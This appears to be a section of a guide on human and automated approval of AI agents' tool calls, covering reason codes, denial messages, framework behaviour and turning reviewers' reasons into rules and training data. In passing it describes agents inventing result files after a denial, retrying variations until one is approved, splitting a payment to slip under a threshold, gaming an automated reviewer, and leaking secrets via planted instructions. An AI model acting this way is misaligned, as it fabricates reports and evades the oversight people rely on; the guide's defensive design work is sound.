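The same method has worked on a larger scale. *Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement* (Rubins, McCoy and colleagues, 2022) describes two health systems that received 623,270 override comments, several hundred a day, and had staff review them every working day. One comment, "already received beta blocker", led staff to another rule that had overlooked carvedilol, and correcting it cut that alert by 97%. Both systems also put a separate feedback link on every alert. It attracted only 2,639 comments, but a larger share of them were about changes the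 alerts needed. Reviewers of agents could use a similar link for complaints about the approval prompt itself, which otherwise get mixed with their reasons for deciding.

### A menu that left out the main problems

*User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports on a trial in 15 primary care clinics that used both a code list and free text. As soon as a doctor opened the chart of a patient with chronic kidney disease and uncontrolled blood pressure, an alert recommended a drug. The doctor had to accept the alert, defer it or choose a reason for overriding it.

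The alert appeared 1,243 times, and doctors overrode it 742 times, or 59.6%.

| Choice | Times chosen | Share of all alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Will repeat the blood pressure measurement | 283 | 22.7% |
| Will review chart | 188 | 15.1% |
| Will discuss with patient | 179 | 14.4% |
| Will order different dose | 11 | 0.9% |
| Other | 81 | 6.5% |
| Deferral: "Remind me next visit" | 182 | 14.6% |

Every override code except "other" was a promise to do something later. Samal and colleagues conclude from the most common choices that doctors understood the recommendation and had sound clinical reasons to wait. That may be true, but doctors could hardly say anything else with these codes. A doctor who thought the alert was wrong could only choose "other" or a harmless promise.

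The 98 comments that doctors typed include objections that the menu had no code for. Some patients had reacted badly to the recommended drug before ("angioedema to ACE!"). One doctor wrote that the patient didn't have the disease at all ("Does not have CKD"). Other doctors weren't responsible for the patient's blood pressure. Doctors also objected to the timing, because the alert appeared when they opened the chart and they may not have seen the patient yet. One wrote "Never met him yet. This field is too early", and another asked in capitals to remove an alert that stopped them from starting a visit. The researchers now consider the timing a major flaw in the design. A count of the codes alone would have suggested that doctors broadly accepted the alert and intended to act on it.

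Doctors chose "other" only 81 times, so at least 17 of the 98 comments presumably came with a different choice. This is a good reason to put a text box beside every code, not only beside "None of these". Not all the comments were informative (one was just "x"), and the researchers sorted them into an existing framework without a full qualitative analysis. The comments therefore show that these problems existed, but not how common each one was.

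Deferring was the only way to dismiss the alert without accepting it or giving a reason. Doctors deferred about one alert in seven, and in 18 cases they deferred again at a later visit. Samal and colleagues suggest that these doctors may have valued the advice but lacked time, or may have deferred to avoid giving a reason. The data don't show which. Deferrals will be just as ambiguous in an approval prompt with a "decide later" button, so the software should log each deferral separately, limit how often a reviewer can postpone the same action and keep the action on hold in the meantime.

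### Letting a language model assign the codes

Reviewers could write only sentences and leave a language model to sort them into codes. They wouldn't have to read a menu, and a developer could apply a new list of codes to old records. The best evidence that this might work comes from an appendix to DelegationBench, but it covers reasons written by models, not by people.

Pochampally took 2,340 answers from three models that had judged proposed actions. Each answer had a label (act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse) and a one-sentence reason. Two other models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, read only the reasons, without the original labels or the names of the models that wrote them, and decided which label each reason supported. These two models agreed with each other on 98.6% of the answers (kappa 0.974).

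| Original label | Reasons that matched it |
|---|---|
| Act | 100.0% |
| Ask for permission | 99.0% |
| Ask for a missing fact | 92.1% |
| Refuse | 56.2% |

Refusals were the exception. The instructions had told the models to refuse only for reasons such as harm, not for missing permission or information. Yet both coders thought that 41 of the 146 refusals were really about missing permission. Counting the labels would give 146 refusals, but the reasons supported only about 82. The mistake went in one direction, since the coders didn't read any of the requests for permission as refusals.

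The 56.2% shows that a label can contradict the reason beside it without anyone noticing, and that blind coding can reveal the mismatch. It is not an estimate of how often a human reviewer's code would contradict their sentence. A company could use blind coding to check its own reviewers' records. If someone chooses "Wrong target" but writes "I'm not allowed to approve this", a model that sees only the sentence should suggest "No authority", and a person can then look at the record.

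The near-perfect agreement between the two coders shows that they were consistent but doesn't establish that they read the sentences correctly, a point Pochampally also makes. The sentences were also unusually easy to code, because the models had just read definitions of the four labels and probably echoed them. In another part of the study, models answered in their own words without seeing any labels, and a different pair of model coders sorted the answers. Those two coders chose the same one of the four labels for only 1,095 of the 1,309 answers both had coded, or 84%.

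Human reviewers write more like the second case, and often much more briefly. No model can tell from "done" or "see above" what was wrong with an action, but it may still return a code. A model that assigns codes therefore needs a "can't tell" option and access to the proposed action as well as the sentence. The record should keep the reviewer's own words and show that software chose the code. It needs the version of the model for the same reason that it needs the version of the code list. People should also code a random sample of 100 or so each month, without seeing the model's choices, so that the team can calculate kappa between the model and a person. (Codes that serve as training labels need stricter checks, which "Turning recorded reasons into rules and training data" covers.)

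### When to ask for a code, a sentence or both

| Situation | What to ask for | Why |
|---|---|---|
| New agent or tool, first few weeks | A sentence | Nobody knows yet which codes it needs |
| Denial or change below the risk level | An optional code, with an optional text box | Anything slower makes denial more costly than approval |
| Denial or change above the risk level | A code and a sentence | The code allows counting, and the sentence explains the case |
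| Approval above the risk level | A code and a sentence | "Risk worth taking" alone would fit any approval |
| Escalation or abstention | A code, plus the question if someone else must decide | The code separates missing authority from missing knowledge |
| New standing rule | A sentence | It has to explain many later actions |
| "None of these" | A sentence | The code is empty without one |

When reviewers give both a reason code and a written explanation, it is better to show the text box first. A reviewer who has just clicked "Excessive scope" may only repeat the code in other words, while one who has written "this role can delete servers" already knows which code to choose. No study above tested the order, so a team could try both orders and compare the explanations.

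Someone should read every sentence filed under "None of these" and add a code if the same cause keeps coming up. Codes that nobody has used for several months can be removed. The list should get a new version number each time it changes.

At the volume in the earlier example, a team may not need software to sort the sentences. If reviewers write 80 reasons a day and each takes ten seconds to read, one developer can read them all in about 13 minutes. Sorting by software becomes worthwhile at several thousand a day, but the developer should still read a random sample, because a model that sorts sentences into existing codes can miss a new cause, just as a menu can.

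## Giving the reason back to the agent during the task

The agent needs a reason for its next step, while a developer can wait until the next morning to read the day's reasons. What the agent receives depends on both the reviewer and the framework the developer used.

### From the denial to the next proposal

When a reviewer denies a tool call, there is no result, so the software puts a message where the result would have gone. The model then reads the conversation, including its request and that message, and plans again.

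Letta's *Human-in-the-loop (HITL) tools* gives an example of this. A user asks an agent to delete all test data, and the agent proposes a command that would empty the whole table. The reviewer denies it because only records older than 30 days should be deleted. Letta returns an error containing "request denied" and the reviewer's reason, and the agent then proposes a command that deletes only those records. Letta pauses this second command for approval too.

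That second pause matters because a reason can only influence what the agent proposes next. The model can write the denied call again, and the pause keeps that call from running. In the billing example, if the agent could appoint administrators another way, without approval, only the wording of the reason would discourage it from doing so.

### What four frameworks send to the model

LangChain, Letta, Neuron AI and OpenAI's Agents SDK make the reason for a denial optional, but they differ in what the model receives when the reviewer gives none.

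| Framework | Decisions offered | What the model receives if the reviewer gives no reason | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | Approve, edit, reject, respond | A statement that the tool did not run, and an instruction not to retry the same call unless the user asks | The message, in the saved conversation |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Approve or reject, once or for the rest of the run | The developer's own text, or a standard rejection if there is none | The decision, in the saved state of the run |
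| Letta | Approve, deny | An error | The error, in the conversation |
| Neuron AI | Approve, reject | A standard rejection with "No specific instruction provided." | The decision and any reason, in the chat history |

If a reviewer denies an action without typing a reason, the agent still receives a default message, which may be better than a hasty reason. In LangChain, the reviewer's text replaces the default, so someone who writes "Too broad" gives the agent a vague objection and removes the instruction not to retry. LangChain advises reviewers of risky tools to make clear whether the agent should give up, ask a question or try something safer. A developer could add that instruction to every denial automatically.

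OpenAI's option to reject for the rest of the run has a different drawback, because it rejects every later call to the same tool, even one that corrects the mistake. If the reviewer uses it on the administrator request, the software will also reject a later request for the billing-viewer role.

What these frameworks save is enough to resume the task, but it is a poor substitute for a decision record. In Neuron AI's, for example, reviewers can change their minds until they have decided on every pending call, and the later answer replaces the earlier one. The history won't show that someone first approved the administrator role and then thought better of it. (Keeping lessons after the task ends is covered under "Turning recorded reasons into rules and training data".)

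### Reject, respond and edit

LangChain's "respond" option is for answering a question that an agent asks the user through a tool, not for denying an action with a comment. It skips the tool and returns the person's reply as a successful result. "Reject" also skips the tool, but returns an error.

If the reviewer picks "respond" for the administrator request and types "The billing-viewer role is enough", the agent receives this text as the result of a successful role assignment. It may then report that the contractor has access, even though nobody has assigned a role. For this reason, LangChain warns against using "respond" to deny an action, but a developer who switches on approval for a tool without restricting the decisions gets all four options. It is safer to list the allowed decisions for each tool and leave out "respond" for any tool that changes something.

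Editing a call can also mislead the model, because the conversation still contains the original call and the result may not match it. LangChain warns that a heavily edited call can lead the model to reconsider its approach and run the tool several times, or do something else unexpected. In the billing example, the agent might see a billing-viewer role instead of the administrator role it requested, treat that as a failure and ask again.

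To reduce this risk, LangChain now adds a note before the result of an edited call to tell the agent that a person replaced the call on purpose. The note shows what ran and includes the instruction "Do not re-issue your original call." Developers can reword the note or switch it off. But the edit has no field for a reason, so the agent learns that the contractor got a narrower role but not that contractors only need to read invoices. It may then propose an administrator role for the next contractor on its list.

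### Three ways to deny the billing request

The table below is an illustration. The last column is a guess about a typical agent, not a test result.

| What the reviewer sends | What the agent can work out | Likely next step |
|---|---|---|
| "Denied" | Something was wrong with the person, the role, the timing or the whole idea | Repeats the request, tries another tool or gives up |
| "Too much access" | The role was too powerful | Picks a smaller role, perhaps one that can still read customer files |
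| "This role can delete servers, and the contractor only needs to read invoices. Use the billing-viewer role, ending 12 October." | What was wrong and what the reviewer would accept | Proposes the billing-viewer role with that end date |

The code would help more if the software attached a standard instruction to it, such as "Choose the least powerful role that allows the task". The reviewer would still only have to click. But the same instruction has to suit every denial with that code, so it can't name the right role.

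### Experiments with explained and unexplained refusals

None of the experiments below involved a person denying an action. The closest is in *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), where software checked each tool call against formal rules and blocked those that broke them. Five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, served simulated customers of a shop, an airline and a phone company. In one condition, the denial message reported only that the call had not run. In the other, it also named the broken rule and gave a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm an exchange. Each model attempted 278 tasks under each condition.

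| | Bare denial | Rule and hint |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls | 983 | 719 |
| Different actions denied | 620 | 526 |
| Denied actions that later ran properly | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |
| Tasks completed | 68.9% | 70.9% |

The explanation reduced repeated attempts, from about 1.6 blocked calls per denied action to 1.4. More agents also met the missing requirement and then completed the action, which is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.02). The gain in completed tasks was small and could be due to chance. Four of the five models completed more tasks with the explanation. The largest completed fewer, but it had received no denial in most of the tasks it lost.

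If people's denials worked the same way, a company that denied 30 different actions a day would save its reviewers six or seven prompts. At five seconds each, that would save about half a minute, while writing the reasons would take ten minutes, so the reasons would be worth writing only if they also improved results or records. Larger models might respond more strongly than these fairly small ones did.

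Sankar and colleagues always gave the rule and the hint together, so we can't tell from their results which one helped. In *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, Xu and Wu (2026) separated the two for tool errors. They made a tool call fail partway through a task, varied the error text and measured how often five OpenAI models recovered. The table covers three kinds of failure, each with 24 scenarios.

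| Error text | Missing permission | Expired login | Rate limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Operation failed." | 0% | 61% | 59% |
| The cause | 0% | 82% | 5% |
| The cause and a general next step | 28% | 84% | 6% |
| The cause and the tool to call next | 53% | 84% | 88% |

Telling agents only that a permission was missing did not help them recover. They could have fixed the problem by logging in again, but they usually stopped. Telling them only that they had hit a rate limit (too many requests in a short time) made recovery much less likely than the message "Operation failed" did, because agents that knew the cause stopped, while those that didn't often tried again. This suggests that "This role can delete servers" might lead an agent to abandon the billing task unless the reviewer adds what it should do instead.

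The suggested step also has to be something the agent can do. Xu and Wu told agents with an expired login to run a terminal command, which the agents had no way to do. Average recovery fell to 45%, from 82% when agents were told only the cause. For GPT-6 Astra, the largest model tested, it fell from 75% to 6%. A reviewer who writes "Set this up in the admin console" may similarly stop an agent that could have assigned the right role with its own tool.

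Recovery was always the right outcome in those tests, but after a denial the agent should sometimes stop. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) included tasks where a data service refused access. Without added guidance, two Qwen models reported the problem in 67% and 50% of runs, and invented a result file in 33% and 50%. When a message after the failed call explained that retrying wouldn't help and that the agent should tell the user, the models reported the problem in all 12 runs and invented nothing. Twelve runs is a small sample, but "Stop and tell the user" looks like a useful sentence to include in a denial when there is no acceptable alternative.

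Woo and colleagues also found that the position of the message matters. When they removed the failed call from the conversation and put the error in the user's earlier message, Llama-3.1-8B kept calling tools in all 60 tests, even with the instruction "Do not call any tool again." A new message after the failed call made it stop in 59 of 60. In most of the models they tested, guidance also worked better in a new message than inside the tool's result, where LangChain and Letta put a reviewer's reason. A developer who moves the reason to a new message should label it as the reviewer's, since the model might otherwise treat it as a new request from the user.

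Models also differ in how they respond to a refusal. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) removed the answers to 557 questions from a search index and had the search tool refuse instead of returning irrelevant passages. Claude Haiku 4.5 admitted not knowing the answer about 50% of the time after a bare refusal, 57% after an explanation, and 81% when the refusal also suggested searching differently or answering "unknown". The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 did so no more than about 7% of the time with any of the refusals, and mostly answered from memory. The comparison with the billing request is weak because an agent can't assign a role from memory, but the results do show that wording that works on one model can fail on a newer one, so a team should retest its denial messages when it changes models.

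### Automated reviewers that explain their denials

The nearest evidence from real work comes from automated reviewers. OpenAI's Codex normally works in a sandbox, which restricts the files it can read and change. When it needs to do something outside the sandbox, an automated reviewer can decide in place of a person. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a denied agent receives the reviewer's rationale and a standard instruction not to pursue the same outcome by a workaround. The agent may continue only with a "materially safer alternative". Otherwise, it must stop and ask the user. If the review times out, the agent is told that a timeout alone doesn't show that the action is unsafe.

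*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that inside OpenAI, Codex finds an acceptable solution after more than half of denials. In the paper's illustrative snapshot, the reviewer denied seven of 720 reviewed actions. Codex then continued by a safer route in four cases and asked the user in three.

Anthropic similarly reports that when the automated reviewer in Claude Code blocks an action, Claude usually finds a safer way or asks the user, but Anthropic doesn't say how often. Both companies are describing their own products, and neither compares denials with and without a reason. The agents might have found the same alternatives after a bare "no", or because of the standard instruction.

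Both products also limit how long an agent can keep trying. Claude Code goes back to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Codex ends the current turn after three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews. Trębacz and colleagues explain that this makes Codex less likely to learn to game the reviewer. Human reviewers need a limit at least as much, because they tire, and an agent that keeps returning with small variations might eventually get one approved. After two or three denials for the same user request, the software could stop the agent and have it ask the user what they need.

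A user who disagrees with Codex's reviewer can approve one retry of the exact action it denied. The retry goes through the reviewer again, which takes the user's approval into account but can still deny it. This lets the user correct a mistaken denial without creating a standing rule.

### What to keep out of the agent's message

The full reason may contain facts that the agent shouldn't have. Suppose the company has decided not to renew the contractor's contract after 12 October, and the contractor doesn't know yet. The reviewer may need to record this decision to explain the end date. But an agent that receives it could repeat it in an email to the contractor, or in a reply to an employee who isn't supposed to know. An attacker who plants instructions in a document that the agent reads might also get the agent to reveal it.

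The text can also outlast the task. OpenAI warns developers to treat the context saved with a paused run as stored data and to keep secrets out of it. Codex keeps transcripts of its automated reviews on the user's computer by default. A company that restricts access to its decision records gains little if the same text is in a chat history that many more people can open.

A precise reason can also show an agent how to get round a control. If a reviewer writes "Payments over 500 need a second approval", the agent may propose two payments of 300. "Ask the finance manager to approve this payment in full" is safer because it gives the agent a next step without revealing the threshold.

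The simplest arrangement is a text box labelled "The agent will read this", with an optional private note beneath it. Most denials need only the first. In the billing example, the reviewer could write:

- **For the agent:** "The contractor only needs to read invoices. Use the billing-viewer role, ending 12 October. Do not give wider access by another route."
- **Private note:** "We are not renewing the contract after 12 October. The contractor has not heard yet."

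The message to the agent is incomplete but true. A false reason would be worse than none, because the agent would base its plans on it and might repeat it to the user.

A reason written for the record can also give the agent too little information. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, had 20 language models explain denied requests under seven sets of rules, including US public housing rules. In one case, a family had too much money to qualify and owned a suitable home. The model's explanation mentioned only the money, so a family acting on it would have been denied again. The standard task was to write two to four sentences for an audit log. In 37% of the explanations that gave at least one complete and correct reason, no change to the facts mentioned would have reversed the denial.

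These explanations were for applicants, but an agent could get stuck in the same way. Suppose the access policy also requires an end date. A reviewer who objects only to the administrator role gives a sound reason for the denial, but the agent may then request a billing-viewer role that never expires. The list of reason codes makes this more likely because reviewers are asked for only the first code that fits. The message to the agent should therefore cover everything that has to change.

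Software could sometimes supply the alternative. Sankar and colleagues used a program to search for small edits that would make denied calls comply with the rules. It found one for 88 of the 252 denials caused by a wrong value, typically in a few milliseconds. They ran the search afterwards, so no agent received these suggestions. An approval prompt could show the edit to the reviewer, who would still have to judge whether it does what the user wanted.

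The decision record should include the exact message the agent received, with any default text or standard instruction the software added. The private note can't show whether the agent ignored a warning about other routes or never received one.

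## Turning recorded reasons into rules and training data

A reason returned to the agent helps with the current task. When the company hires another contractor next month, the agent will start a new conversation and may propose the administrator role again. The company can prevent this by turning the correction into a standing rule, or by collecting many records to train or test the model. People can read a rule and delete it if it is wrong. Training can improve the agent in cases that no rule mentions, but it takes longer and is hard to undo.

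### From a correction to a standing rule

*TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo et al., 2026) describes software that turns users' corrections into rules for coding agents without changing the model. A language model checks each user message for a possible correction. If it finds one, another step uses the recent conversation to identify what the user rejects, what they still accept and what lasting requirement might follow, with exact quotations as evidence. The software then compares this requirement with its existing rules and keeps, revises, replaces or adds a rule. If the requirement or its scope is still unclear, the software adds nothing.

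A few words can determine whether an instruction has a lasting effect in TellOnce. It stores "in this project, do not add new dependencies" as a rule for that project, but doesn't store "for this refactor only, add no dependencies". If there is already a rule about short answers, "from now on, be more detailed" changes it, but "be detailed this time" does not.

The reason given for the billing denial was "The contractor needs to read invoices, but this role can delete servers". It contains no words of this kind, so TellOnce might well treat it as specific to the task, which would match the record's default of "this case only". A reviewer who wants a rule would have to write something like "From now on, give contractors who only check bills the billing-viewer role."

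TellOnce then decides how to enforce the rule.

| Kind of rule | What TellOnce does with it |
|---|---|
| Applies everywhere, and ordinary code can test it (a word limit, for example) | Code checks it |
| Has conditions or needs interpretation | A language model checks it against written criteria |
| Clear, but no check passes validation | The agent reads it, but nothing checks it |
| Ambiguous | The rule stays inactive |

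The billing rule depends on whether the contractor only needs to check bills, so a language model would have to check it. Before a check goes live, TellOnce writes three to nine example cases in which an agent obeys the rule, breaks it or does something the rule doesn't cover. A separate model call labels the examples without access to the intended answers, and the check then has to give the right result on every one. If it fails, TellOnce can revise it up to three times.

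During later tasks, the checks run at three points. Before a tool call, a failed check can block the proposed action. After the call, it can only report the problem, because the action has already happened. Before the agent replies to the user, a failed check can trigger a revision request, with a limit of three requests per user message. A check that lacks the evidence to decide returns "unknown", which doesn't block anything. That is reasonable for a rule about comments in code, but for a rule about an administrator role, sending an "unknown" to a person would be safer.

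The agent can appeal a check's verdict once per reply by supplying evidence. A separate model call then upholds the verdict, overturns it or leaves it uncertain. A successful appeal applies only to that output, and only while the output stays unchanged. It doesn't change the rule, so a badly worded rule can cause the same dispute in the next task. A company using this design could log successful appeals and show them to whoever wrote the rule.

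### How well the rules work

Zhou and colleagues started from evidence that agents often break rules they can see. They extracted 142 corrections that one user made during two months of work with coding agents. They turned 19 of these into new tasks with 29 preferences to check, and built the rules only from the other 123. Six models followed 31.6% of the preferences without any rules, 55.0% with all the rules in view and 70.1% when the rules came with explicit conditions and checks. Mem0, a general memory system that retrieves past corrections, reached 42.5%.

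The main experiments used three simulated users with different preferences. The simulated users first corrected the agents during a set of learning tasks. Zhou and colleagues then froze the rules and counted how often the agents broke at least one preference in new tasks, without further corrections. ClawArena tests agents on files that change during the task, and the MemoryArena tasks involve planning group travel. PGMem, another memory system, was the strongest competitor.

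| Test and model | No memory | PGMem | TellOnce's rules as text only | TellOnce with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8% | 73.6% | 49.8% | 34.7% |
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0% | 81.5% | 55.5% | 39.2% |
| ClawArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8% | 88.1% | 84.7% | 68.8% |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.5% | 36.5% | 14.3% | 13.6% |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2% | 15.6% | 14.1% | 12.6% |
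| MemoryArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8% | 32.7% | 17.2% | 14.5% |

On MemoryArena, almost all of the improvement came from showing the agent well-written rules, and the checks added little. On ClawArena, the checks prevented violations in about another 15% of answers, but agents still broke a preference in at least a third of their answers, so a learned rule can't replace an approval prompt for a dangerous action.

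The agents didn't get better at the tasks themselves. Their scores stayed within about 1.6 points of the best alternative. In a separate test, TellOnce learned from feedback about how to complete 60 coding tasks and was then tried on 49 others. The quality of the agents' first answers rose slightly, from 36.4 to 38.2 for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 37.0 to 38.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

TellOnce may work less well with real users than these results suggest. One model, GPT-6 Luna, played the simulated users, learned the rules, ran the checks and scored the results. If it misinterprets a preference, its check and its score may both be wrong in the same way, which would raise TellOnce's score more than those of rivals that don't use such checks. Zhou and colleagues compared the simulation with 790 moments in five researchers' real work. The simulation was good at predicting when a researcher would correct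 the agent, but its corrections matched the researcher's preference only 66.8% of the time.

### How far one denial should reach

Deciding whether to make a rule is easier than deciding what it should cover. In a test with 192 instructions, TellOnce correctly made no rules from the 48 that applied to only one task or the 24 that didn't specify when they applied. It accepted 113 of the 120 that should have become lasting rules, but captured the behaviour, scope and conditions faithfully for only 105. These instructions were also clearer than most denials, such as the billing denial, which fits several rules equally well.

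| Rule someone might draw from the denial | What could happen next |
|---|---|
| "Do not make contractor-17 an administrator." | The agent proposes the same role for the next contractor |
| "Do not make contractors administrators." | The agent picks another role that can read customer files |
| "Give contractors who only check bills the billing-viewer role, until their contract ends." | The agent handles similar requests correctly and other jobs as before |
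| "Contractors may only have the billing-viewer role." | A contractor hired to repair servers can't do the work |
| "Ask a person before assigning any role." | Reviewers get many more prompts about routine requests |

One experiment shows how much harm an overly broad lesson can do. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) had a language model summarise 200 documents for a simulated user, who edited each summary. The user wanted different styles for five kinds of document, such as bullet points for Wikipedia pages and a playful story for news articles. The researchers measured the editing by counting the tokens (words or parts of words) that the user added, removed or replaced.

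| What the agent learned from the edits | Total editing, summaries | Total editing, emails |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One preference for everything, updated after every edit | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Separate preferences, retrieved for similar documents | 32,974 | 10,058 |
| The user's true preferences, given in advance | 6,573 | 1,851 |

For summaries, learning one general preference was worse than learning nothing, though it helped a little with emails. Even the method that kept preferences separate made a guess closest to the correct one of the five summary styles only 48% of the time. It had to infer the preference from the edits alone. A sentence from the user might have settled many of these cases, but Gao and colleagues didn't test that.

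A company can easily test a proposed rule against past decision records. Before adopting "Contractors may only have the billing-viewer role", it could check the rule against the last 200 role assignments for contractors. If reviewers had approved other roles in 60 of them, someone should look at those 60 before the rule starts to block similar requests.

### What a denial, an edit and a reason each teach a model

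Records can also become training data, and each part of a record teaches something different.

| Part of the record | What it supplies | In the billing case | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | A negative label | This action was wrong | Which part was wrong, and what would have been right |
| Edited action | A preferred alternative | Billing viewer until 12 October is better than administrator with no end date | Whether the role, the end date or both mattered |
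| Written reason | The feature that was wrong | The role can delete servers | Other faults that the reviewer didn't mention |

Researchers, including Gao and colleagues, have used edits and written comments in this way for some time. Scheurer and colleagues had earlier asked people to comment on a model's answers, had the model revise each answer to fit the comment, and trained it on the revisions. More recent studies have compared training with and without written reasons, though they train a reward model, which scores behaviour so that another system can learn to get higher scores.

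A reward model often learns from pairs in which a person preferred one option to the other. If r is the score it gives an option, the usual formula for the chance that a person prefers A to B is:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) ÷ (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If the model scores the billing-viewer role at 2 and the administrator role at 0, it predicts an 88% chance that a reviewer will prefer the billing-viewer role. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded choices. But if every edit in the records both reduces the role and adds an end date, a model that scores actions only by whether they have an end date will fit those choices perfectly. It might score a seven-day administrator role above a billing-viewer role with no end date.

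Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, address this problem with simulated robots. In their example, a person always prefers that the robot pick up a large red box instead of a small blue one, so the reward model can't tell whether size or colour matters. The person therefore adds a reason, such as "because it picks up the large box". The method represents the robot's behaviour and the reason as lists of numbers, φ and ψ, and splits the behaviour into two parts:

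part related to the reason = (φ · ψ ÷ |ψ|²) × ψ

remaining part = φ − part related to the reason

Training makes the first part account for the person's choice. The stricter version also trains the remaining part to score both options equally, so colour can't explain the preference.

When conditions changed between training and testing, the method was up to 1.5 times as accurate as the alternatives, and robots that learned from its scores did up to twice as well on new tasks. However, the method treats every reason as correct, so a careless reason would direct the model to the wrong feature.

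*Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) had a more mixed result. Three people compared pairs of behaviours without knowing which method had produced them. At two settings, adding reasons to the preference labels raised the score from 33.1% to 65.4% and from 23.1% to 66.6%. But preference labels with regularisation (an extra constraint on what the model learns) and no reasons scored higher, at 68.3% and 81.8%. Adding reasons to the regularised version gave 67.2% and 80.0%, so the reasons made no clear difference once the constraint was in place.

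The two studies give some support to the idea that reasons help when the choices themselves are ambiguous. But neither involved a language model that proposes tool calls, or reviewers who were busy with other work, so a company can't assume that training on its reviewers' written reasons will improve its agent.

Testing an agent requires much less data than training one. A developer can give a new version of the agent the original billing request and see which role it proposes. Zhou and colleagues created 19 tasks of this kind. They kept only recurring problems, removed duplicates and dropped cases that nobody could attempt without the original conversation. Only about one correction in seven remained, so most of a company's records will probably be unsuitable for testing.

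### When a requested change is not a rejection

Not every denial or edit is evidence of a mistake. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026), which develops the Qwen models, had to decide which user messages were. It collected conversations between senior software engineers at its company and a coding assistant. A language model labelled each user message as positive, negative or neutral about the assistant's previous work, producing 535,737 labels. Excluding the opening request of each conversation, 76.6% were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive.

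The labelling instructions include several cases in which a user asks for a change:

| Situation | User's message | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant built the "remember me" option that the user had asked for | "Change 'remember me' to auto-login." | Neutral, because the assistant had followed the original request |
| The assistant chose a login method, and the user hadn't specified one | "Use session-based authentication instead." | Neutral, because the user is adding a preference |
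| The assistant restructured the code when the user wanted only a dark mode | "Revert it—just add a color toggle." | Negative, because the assistant did more than the user asked |

The same edit to an agent's action can mean different things. If an employee asked for read-only access and the agent proposed an administrator role, changing it to a billing-viewer role corrects a mistake. If the employee asked for an administrator role and then changed their mind, the agent had followed the original request. A developer needs that request to tell which happened, which is another reason to keep it in the record.

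The boundary between negative and neutral messages isn't always clear, even with detailed instructions. Under those instructions, "I don't want X, I want Y" counts as negative if the assistant has already built X, which is hard to reconcile with the neutral label for the login method. Two people could label the same message differently and each cite a rule.

The instructions also separate what the user expressed from whether it was fair. If a user complains that the assistant can't read a file, but another program has locked it, the label is negative and the complaint is marked unreasonable. Developers should then give the example less weight or discard it. If a user approves code with an obvious bug, the label is positive, but the instructions forbid using it as a good example. Approval of a dangerous action should be treated the same way, if someone notices the danger.

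The instructions allow a corrected pair only when the user rejected the work, the assistant corrected it and the user accepted the correction. Only 9,253 of the labelled messages led to such pairs. In an approval system, the denied administrator role and the approved billing-viewer role would qualify if the record links the two decisions.

The Qwen Team then trained models on these conversations and tested them on repairing code. It first tried to reduce the influence of work that users had rejected.

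| Weight given to rejected work | Average score on three tests |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (the same as other work) | 41.8% |
| 0.8 | 44.4% |
| 0.5 | 35.1% |
| 0 (discarded) | 37.2% |

Discarding the rejected work made the model worse, probably because that work still contained useful examples of code. It worked better to make the model less likely to produce the work users had rejected and more likely to produce the work they had praised. This raised the score on one standard test from 54.2% to 59.8%, and on an internal test from 14.8% to 28.1%.

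The result suggests that negative labels from ordinary work can improve an agent. It doesn't show whether written reasons help, because training used only whether the feedback was positive, neutral or negative. A denial at an approval prompt may be a more precise label, since it concerns one tool call, while the team's labels each covered everything the assistant had done since the user's previous message.

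### How wrong labels get into the data

Labels taken from approval decisions contain two kinds of error, and reason codes can correct only one of them. Suppose reviewers see 1,000 proposed actions, of which 50 are bad. They deny 10 of the bad actions, along with 20 good ones that they deny for reasons unrelated to the agent, such as an outage or a change of plan.

| | Decisions alone | Decisions with accurate reason codes |
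|---|---|---|
| Denials used as examples of bad actions | 30 | 10 |
| Good actions among them | 20 (67%) | 0 |
| Approvals used as examples of good actions | 970 | 970 |
| Bad actions among them | 40 (4.1%) | 40 (4.1%) |
| Bad actions labelled correctly | 10 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Apparent error rate of the agent | 3% | 1% |

Without reason codes, two-thirds of the denials would teach the agent to avoid something harmless. With the codes, a developer can remove those 20 denials. But the 40 bad actions that reviewers approved have no code, because the reviewers thought they were fine. The model would be trained on four bad actions labelled as good for every one labelled as bad. Removing the 20 denials also moves the apparent error rate further from the true 5%. A rate calculated from coded denials, like the one under "Reason codes and free text", counts only the mistakes that reviewers noticed.

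Those 40 approvals do more damage than random errors would, because they probably involve the bad actions that are hardest to spot. A model trained to win approval could learn to produce more such actions. The Qwen Team saw something similar when it trained models to build web pages. Automated judges that looked only at code and screenshots gave higher scores to longer code, so the models learned to write more and more of it. This stopped when the judge used the page in a browser instead.

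A careful second reviewer who checks a random 100 of the 970 approvals should find about four bad ones. That would put the true rate between about 2% and 10%, which is useful as a warning but leaves most of the 40 bad approvals in the data. Later events can reveal others, for example when someone reverses an approved action or it causes an incident. The developer should then correct the training label but keep the original decision in the record.

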